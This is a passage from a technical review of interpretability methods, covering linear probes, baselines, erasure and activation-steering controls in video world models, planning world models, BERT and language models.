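| Angle between two balls' paths | 0.54 (+0.59) | 0.33 (+0.31) | 0.03 (−0.02) |
| Radius of a rolling ball | 0.99 (+0.68) | 0.97 (+0.56) | 0.95 (+0.37) |

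Speed is a weak test because the input baseline already predicts it well. Gravity and launch angle are more informative. Their probes stayed 0.40 to 0.69 above the baseline in all three models, even with the cleanest input the researchers measured.

The result for radius shows that Kneifl and colleagues put it too strongly when they conclude that the models construct this information rather than find it in the input. The size of the ball is visible in the first frame, yet Wan's activations beat the baseline by 0.68. The averaged area grows with the ball, so the average input inside it carries little information about size. When the average covers the whole frame, the lead falls to 0.04. A clean video also shows the ball's path, which determines gravity, so the large lead for gravity shows only that the model makes gravity easier to read.

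A baseline with a negative R² can also make a probe's lead look too large. For the sideways direction of the flying ball, the probe on Wan had an R² of 0.49, but its reported lead was 1.58 because the baseline scored −1.09. Predicting the mean would score 0, which would reduce the lead to 0.49.

### Decoy regions and the leak from tracking

To average around the object, the researchers needed its true position from the simulator. This can leak the target. If $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$ are the heights of a flying ball at three times separated by $\Delta t$, then gravity is

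$$g = -\frac{z_1 - 2z_2 + z_3}{\Delta t^2}.$$

The positions of the averaged areas therefore reveal gravity by themselves. If the activations encode where in the frame they come from, a probe could use that position to predict gravity even if the model never computed it. Averaging over the whole clip hides some of this information, but probably not all of it.

Kneifl and colleagues used decoy areas of the same size to test whether tracking an object leaks its trajectory to the probe. One decoy copied the object's motion on the opposite side of the frame, where there was no object. Probes on this decoy could still partly decode directional quantities, so tracking does leak the trajectory. A decoy that stayed at its starting point gave much lower scores. The area on the object gave substantially higher scores than either decoy, so the leak can't fully explain them.

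They also probed the activations from a single moment of the compressed video. For gravity, R² was 0.41 to 0.81, compared with 0.07 to 0.12 for the clean compressed video. Using a single moment removes most of the ball's path, but its position still gives a clue about gravity. With the ranges they used for gravity, launch speed and starting height, the ball's height alone would predict gravity with an R² of about 0.2 halfway through the clip and 0.5 at the end. A regression on the position of the averaged area would be an easy baseline to add. An untrained network, like the one Jain and Wu probed, would be another useful comparison.

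### Transfer to new scenes

The researchers next changed the scene without refitting the probes' weights. They replaced the wooden floor with a checkerboard, the ball with a can, the view from above with a view from the side, or two colliding balls with five. Applied directly, the probes had a median R² of 0.16 and negative scores in 26 of 57 tests. But the median correlation between predictions and true values was 0.896, so most of the error came from the wrong scale or offset.

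Correcting the scale and offset with ten videos from the new scene gave a median R² of 0.88 for Wan and 0.91 for CogVideoX, compared with 0.98 for both in the original scenes. Open-Sora's median fell from 0.84 to 0.30. Its probes had scored nearly as well as the others for several quantities in the original scenes, so ordinary held-out scores mostly did not show the difference that appeared in the new scene.

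This is good evidence that the probes for Wan and CogVideoX don't depend on one background or shape. It does less to rule out the tracking leak, because the averaged area follows the object in the new scenes too. The tests covered only rolling and colliding balls, so it is unknown whether the gravity and launch-angle probes transfer.

### Near-perfect position scores and failed plans

A robot or game-playing agent can plan with a world model by predicting the results of many action sequences and choosing the best one. LeWorldModel, one such network, encodes each video frame as a list of numbers and learns to predict the next list from the agent's action. Singh (2026) rebuilt it in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* for TwoRoom, a simple task in which a red dot moves between two rooms joined by a door.

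Singh trained one version from the released configuration files and another after correcting four undocumented details of the input. A linear probe recovered the dot's position with an R² of 0.9977 from the first and 0.9971 from the second, yet the first version's error at predicting the next encoding was 36 times as large as the second's. Singh attributes this mainly to the first version receiving only one of the five actions whose result it had to predict. The movement implied by that one action was typically wrong by about twice the distance the dot moved.

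The position scores were never likely to reveal this. Let $r_i$ be how much redder pixel $i$ is than in an empty arena, and let $x_i$ be the pixel's horizontal coordinate. If the dot always has the same size and colour, the total $R = \sum_i r_i$ is constant, and the dot's horizontal position is

$$x = \frac{1}{R}\sum_i x_i r_i.$$

The probed variable is a linear function of the pixels, so a regression on the raw image should also score close to 1. The encoder can barely improve on that baseline, so its high score is no evidence of a learned world model under the definition from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg.

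Singh tested planning with the corrected version, the original authors' released network, and an earlier network trained without the corrections and with different settings. Each had 50 attempts per condition. The goal was a frame from later in a recorded episode:

| Network, from most to least accurate at predicting one step | Goal 25 frames later, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames later, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 frames later, 150 steps allowed |
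|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected version | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Released network | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Earlier version | 78% | 54% | 80% |

For nearby goals, the networks that predicted the next step more accurately also planned better, although 50 attempts are too few to establish the differences. For distant goals, the least accurate network did best by far, and the other two ended up further from the goal, on average, than an agent taking random actions. Each network was trained only once, so the ranking might change with another training run.

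Singh partly blames the choice of distant goals. Only episodes that ran out of time were long enough to supply them, so nearly all of these goals were places where a failing agent happened to stop. But the earlier network reached 80 percent of them, so most were reachable. The position scores suggest that the encoder isn't the cause either, which leaves the predictions over many steps and the way the planner uses them as possible causes.

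An earlier mistake shows another limit of probing. For three training runs, Singh tested planning in a simplified 32-pixel copy of the arena that looked almost identical to the real one. Planning with every network did worse than taking random actions, while a position probe kept an R² of 0.99. The probe's test frames came from the real arena, so the unfamiliar images given to the planner did not affect its score.

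### Following the predictions over time

Since position probes test the encoder, a separate measure has to test the predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if two conditions hold. Let $r(s)$ be the encoding of a true state $s$, $f$ the true effect of an action $a$, and $\hat f$ the model's prediction of that effect in the encoding. The first condition is

$$\hat f(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a)),$$

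so that predicting from the current encoding gives the same result as waiting for the real outcome and encoding that. The second is that different states always have different encodings.

To test the first condition, they let the model predict $H$ steps ahead from its own predictions, then compute R² between the result and the encoding of what really happened. They call this R² latent rollout consistency. Probes give partial evidence on the second condition.

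Researchers trained three kinds of world model on simple control tasks. In one task, CartPole, a moving cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. The results show that a model can do well on either consistency or reward and poorly on the other. One version of TD-MPC2 earned a reward of 865, close to the 878 it earned when given the exact physical state, but its consistency fell from 79.5 percent after 10 steps to 5 percent after 30. LeWorldModel trained on images had a consistency of 96.7 percent after 10 steps but earned a reward of only 151, compared with 757 when given exact states.

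TD-MPC2 learns from rewards, so its controller may compensate for poor predictions or use shortcuts that work only for this task. LeWorldModel learns without rewards and depends on planning, but swinging up the pole takes much longer than 10 steps.

Velocity explains part of the problem with images. When the researchers gave LeWorldModel only one frame, a velocity probe's error was 130 percent of the error with shuffled targets, compared with about 10 percent for three frames. Supplying the true velocities reduced the error to 1.3 percent and raised consistency to 99.6 percent, but the reward rose only from 151 to 178.

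Another experiment replaced the images with scrambled versions of the exact state, using reversible scrambling so that no information was lost. LeWorldModel still solved the task after one layer of scrambling, when the position probe's error was about 0.5 percent of the shuffled error, but failed after two layers, when it was just over 1.5 percent. Both errors would count as near-perfect scores in most probing studies.

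Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models they studied solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. That seems too broad, since LeWorldModel with exact states solved CartPole with 99.9 percent consistency after 30 steps, but it fits the models trained on images much better. A model with low consistency can still be useful for planning. In a simulation with perfect dynamics and a slightly noisy encoder, consistency collapsed while both the probe scores and the reward could stay high.

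## Testing whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can pass every control for nuisance variables even if its target variable has no effect on the network's output. Suppose the later layers depend on the activations $h$ only through a weighted sum $c \cdot h$, and changing the target by one unit moves the activations by a vector $u$. The output then responds to the target only if $c \cdot u$ isn't zero. The probe's score depends on $u$ and the noise around it, but not on $c$, so probing alone can't show whether the network uses the target.

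Networks can carry variables that are useless for their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020, in print 2021), Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense couldn't help with that task, yet probes recovered the tense of new sentences with 78 to 83 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. Probes of networks trained on the same number of mixed-tense pairs scored 80 to 83 percent. Much of the tense information apparently came from the pretrained word vectors at the input, since accuracy was only 60 to 63 percent when the word vectors were initially random.

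### Three kinds of edit

To test for use, a researcher runs the network up to one layer, edits the activations, runs the remaining layers and compares the output with the unedited run. Let $\hat w$ be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The usual edits are:

- Shifting along the direction: $h' = h + \alpha\hat w$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the shift.
- Erasing the direction: $h' = h - (\hat w \cdot h)\,\hat w$. LEACE is a more careful version.
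- Swapping in the value from another input, the donor: $h' = h + \big(\hat w \cdot (h_{\text{donor}} - h)\big)\hat w$. Researchers also swap whole activation vectors, which transfers everything stored there.

A large shift may produce activations that never occur naturally. Swapping reduces that risk because the new value comes from a real input. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of a recurrent world model, also uses donors whose activations are otherwise similar to the recipient's. Whole-vector swaps need their own controls. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), swapping in activations from another mention of the same candidate answer left that answer in place 98.2 percent of the time, and noise of equal size had almost no effect.

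### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020, in print 2021), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues turned erasure into a general test of whether a model uses a property. They removed a grammatical property from BERT's last layer by iterative nullspace projection, then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. Before the removal, it was right 94 percent of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

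| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

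The probes found phrase boundaries easily, but removing that information did not hurt the model's predictions. Removing part-of-speech information clearly hurt them. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing 738 random dimensions from BERT's 768-dimensional layer does nearly as much damage as removing the information about grammatical relations.

Whether a model uses a variable can depend on the task. Information about where phrases end was useless to BERT in this experiment, where it could see the word it had to predict. The information was slightly useful when the researchers hid that word: removing it lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 percent, compared with 57.3 percent for the random control.

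Erasing a property also removes whatever is correlated with it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving BERT's output layer the true labels and retraining it. Accuracy recovered to at least 92.7 percent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached 73.8 percent. The check is somewhat lenient, because retraining with the labels improved accuracy by 3 to 4 points even when nothing had been erased.

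### Shifts in two Atari world models

Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, applied probes and shifts to IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to predict the next frame of an Atari game. IRIS compresses each frame into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, while DIAMOND is a diffusion model. These are the R² scores for Breakout at each network's best layer:

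| Variable | IRIS, linear | IRIS, nonlinear | DIAMOND, linear | DIAMOND, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Ball, vertical | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Paddle | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

In Pong, linear probes scored 0.97 and 0.98 for the ball. Zhang concludes that the encoding is approximately linear because the gaps between linear and nonlinear probes were small. That holds at the best layers, but at one later layer of DIAMOND, the linear probe scored −0.27 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, while the nonlinear probe scored 0.91.

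The baselines are weak. For the ball's horizontal position, raw pixels scored −1.31, a random network −1.21 and shuffled labels −0.51. Scores this far below zero suggest that the fixed ridge penalty was too small for these baselines. The component of IRIS that compresses the frames is a better baseline. It scored 0.83, and the transformer added only 0.02.

Zhang then shifted the activations at IRIS's layer 5 along each probe direction and measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the predictions before and after the shift, which is zero if the predictions don't change. The correlation between the size of the shift and the divergence was 0.97 for both ball coordinates and for the paddle. Zhang takes this as confirmation that the network uses these representations.

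Almost any direction would pass this test. For small shifts,

$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2\,\hat w^\top F \hat w,$$

where $F$ describes how sensitive the predictions are to each direction. The choice of direction changes only the constant in front of $\alpha^2$, and multiplying by a constant doesn't change a correlation. If the sizes of the shifts are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the correlation between $|\alpha|$ and $\alpha^2$ is $\sqrt{15/16}$, or about 0.97. A nuisance direction or a random one would give the same number, as long as the predictions depend on it at all.

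The size of the effect is more informative, but it raises a problem of its own. At $\alpha = 40$, the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle and 0.002 for the ball. A competent player moves the paddle to meet the ball, so a probe for the ball may partly read the paddle. Since the divergence grows with the square of the shift, a ball direction with a component of only 0.25 along the paddle direction would produce

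$$0.25^2 \times 0.033 \approx 0.002,$$

which is the whole effect.

Zhang reports no comparison with a random or nuisance direction, and describes shifts along a single direction as a coarse intervention. A stronger experiment would be to check the predicted frame. A shift intended to move the ball five pixels to the left should move it about that far and leave the paddle in place, and the opposite shift should move the ball to the right.

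### A mixed direction works through either variable

The paddle is one case of a general problem. The earlier network had one noisy activation for the target and another for a nuisance variable, and the two variables agreed in 90 percent of the probe's training examples. The probe's weights on these activations were 0.40 and 0.24, so a shift of length 1 along its direction raises the target's activation by 0.86 and the nuisance variable's by 0.51. If the later layers use only the nuisance variable, the output still changes, and a researcher who sees the change will wrongly attribute it to the target.

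A model's own answer can be the nuisance variable here too. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a steering vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations for correct and wrong answers. They added it to the activations of Gemma-3-4B on questions about social bias and safety. This pushed the model towards whichever answer it had initially given more probability, even when that answer was wrong.

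Yu and colleagues found the same pattern with probes. On Qwen2.5-7B, they trained a probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model found more probable. The probe then picked the correct answer to 78 percent of new science questions. They conclude that such directions follow the model's answer probabilities rather than concepts like correctness. But a model usually gives the most probability to the answer that best fits its knowledge, so these experiments can't distinguish "probable" from "correct as far as the model knows".

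### Comparison directions

The simplest control is to repeat the intervention with random directions of equal length, and some published effects fail this test. *CogBias* (2026) steered language models away from cognitive biases with probe directions and compared them with 100 random directions. The difference wasn't statistically significant in any of the eight combinations of direction and model. Disrupting the activations in any direction may have been enough to reduce the biases.

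Steering along a random direction can also push a model's behaviour one way. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points. Compared with that control, the probe direction raised the outcome by 23.7 points and its reverse lowered it by 17.8. A comparison with only the unsteered model would have understated the increase and overstated the decrease.

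A direction can have a larger effect than random directions without that effect being specific to the target. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) point out in *SteerCheck* that nearly all random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular to the tested one. Vectors of equal length can also change a model's predictions by different amounts, because networks are more sensitive to some directions than to others. *SteerCheck* therefore scales the directions so that they all change the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

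They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less sycophantic, which raised their behavioural score by 4.23. The 95th percentile was 2.35 for random directions and 3.84 for random mixtures of the eight strongest principal components. They built a third set from the same pairs of examples as the vector, choosing the sign of each pair's difference at random. Its 95th percentile was 4.12, and 4 of its 320 directions beat the real vector, so the vector failed their strict test.

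But those four directions had cosine similarities above 0.80 with the real vector. If all the pairs differ in roughly the same way, randomly flipping the signs of their differences often leaves much of the original direction intact. The failed test is therefore weak evidence against the vector.

When researchers can name the nuisance variable, they should test its direction as well. They fit a probe for it on the same examples, scale its direction to the same dose, and compare its effect with that of the target direction. If the nuisance direction changes the outcome just as much, the experiment gives no reason to attribute the effect to the target variable. The results can differ between models. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) reports that Llama responded selectively to the direction for its task, but Qwen responded about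 as much to several other structured directions of the same size.

### Checking that only the predicted consequences follow

The most convincing experiments test a detailed prediction of what an edit to the activations should do. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations without changing the written text, then checked how the model applied the next move.

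In two versions of the task, the next state followed from the edited bit 80 and 91 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers changed the next move and kept the edit, the answer changed as the rules required, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards one answer. This is strong evidence that the model uses the edited value to compute its answer.

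Successful steering doesn't always work this way. Shih and colleagues also tested function vectors, which average a model's internal activity over prompts that demonstrate a task. To make Qwen produce past tenses, they needed a vector 77 times as long as the natural difference between prompts with correct and shuffled examples. To make Llama translate into Spanish, they needed one 26 times as long. Swapping in the natural activations at the steered layer alone gave less than 2 percent of the gain from swapping them at all the remaining layers. The vectors changed the answers, but they evidently did not recreate the state that the models normally use.

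In a world model, an edit's predicted consequences extend over time, so *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires the edit to start the intended future trajectory, not just change an immediate readout. The probe's own score is an especially poor outcome measure, because moving activations along the probe's direction changes that score by construction. In *Reading the Room*, erasing a "confusion" direction changed the probe's score by 0.586, but two other measures changed no more than they did for random directions. A routing decision inside the system also changed, which is better evidence of use.

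### Decodable but apparently unused

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies small networks that predict closing brackets, which requires finding the most recent bracket that is still open. Probes could also decode the nesting depth, with a correlation of 0.67, and to a lesser extent the distance between brackets.

Erasing two directions for distance had no effect on accuracy, while erasing two random ones lowered it by 20 percentage points on average. Erasing depth had no effect in the harder versions of the task. But blocking attention from each closing bracket to its matching opening bracket lowered accuracy by 97 points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random attention link.

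In an appendix, however, Sharma and colleagues also removed the probe directions from the vectors that determine where the network attends, and attention to the right bracket collapsed. The network apparently does use this information to direct its attention. The first experiment didn't detect that use because it edited a different part of the computation, so erasing a variable at one point can't show that the network never uses it.

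### Steerable but not decodable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) also reports the opposite result. It tested function vectors on 12 tasks in six language models, or 72 cases, and compared them with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers. In 10 cases, steering worked but the answer didn't appear in the logit lens output at any layer. In only three cases, the answer appeared but steering failed.

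On the task of naming countries' capitals, steering Llama-3.1-8B reached 88 percent accuracy, while the logit lens had the right answer among its top ten tokens for at most 5.6 percent of countries. Steering worked best at early layers, but the answers became readable in late layers, if at all. This makes sense if the vector specifies the task and the remaining layers compute the answer.

A nonlinear probe recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, leaving five of 72 in which every decoder failed. Three of those five concern the colours of objects. The nonlinear probe had the right colour in its top ten more than 80 percent of the time, but a control probe trained on shuffled answers did at least as well because there are so few colours. The test therefore couldn't detect colour information even if it was there. In the other two cases, first letters and synonyms, each probe was trained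 on only about 70 words. The decoders were also applied to activations without steering, so they couldn't detect anything that the steering vector added.

### Different depths in video models

Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Hand of Physics* that decodability and causal influence peak at different depths in three video generators. They trained linear probes to tell physically possible clips from impossible ones, and the probes worked best at layer 22 in WAN, 21 in CogVideoX and 17 in LTX. They then added noise to one layer at a time during generation and measured how much this lowered the finished video's plausibility, as scored by the probes. In WAN and CogVideoX, noise in the early layers lowered plausibility the most, with the largest effect around layers 3 to 5 in WAN. LTX was sensitive to noise in both early and late layers.

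A researcher who intervened only where the probe scored best would therefore miss the most sensitive layers. But the experiment doesn't show where these models use physics, because the noise corrupts everything in a layer, and damage to an early layer passes through all the later ones. The probes might also score a video as implausible just because it is badly drawn.

A more specific experiment would erase only the plausibility direction at each layer and compare the result with that of erasing random directions at an equal dose. It would also need a measure other than the probe, such as whether objects in the video vanish or change shape. Kneifl and colleagues came closer to this test by adding a probe's direction back into a video model, which reversed the way a ball rolled.
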